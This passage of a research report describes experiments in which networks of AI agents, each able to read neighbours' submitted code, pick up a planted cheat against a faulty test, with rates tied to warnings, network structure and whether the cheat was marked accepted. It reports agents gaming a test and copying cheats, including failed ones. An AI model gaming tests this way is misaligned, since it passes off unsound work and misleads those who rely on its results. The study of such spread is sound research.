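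In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and made one agent in each network cheat in every round. Each agent could read the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Where honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Where they posted warnings about the faulty test, it reached only 12 per cent.

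This is strong evidence of local spread but not of hub influence, because the networks had no hubs. Every agent had six neighbours, and Vaid varied only whether those neighbours were also linked to each other. Cheating reached 26 per cent of agents on the clustered networks and 34 per cent on the randomly linked ones, but the experiment was too small to establish a difference between the two network types.

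A hub might be more vulnerable in this setting than in the earlier simulations. Under proportional imitation, a single defector among 60 neighbours rarely gets a chance to convert a hub, but an agent that reads all its neighbours' work lacks that protection. If 5 per cent of agents cheat at random, an agent with six neighbours has about a 26 per cent chance of seeing at least one cheat, while an agent with 60 has about a 95 per cent chance. If the hub then cheated too, 60 others would see it. The hub would also be more likely to see a warning, and could pass it on to the same 60 neighbours.

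Vaid's smaller experiments also come closer than the cooperation experiments to testing whether agents copy success. The same cheat spread more when the shared record marked it as accepted. Among agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in the networks, 96 per cent copied an accepted cheat, but only 68 per cent did when the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Success made copying more likely, but many agents still copied a method that had failed, which proportional imitation does not allow.

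The response again depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. A hub that behaved this way would be unlikely to pass the cheat on, however many of its neighbours cheated.
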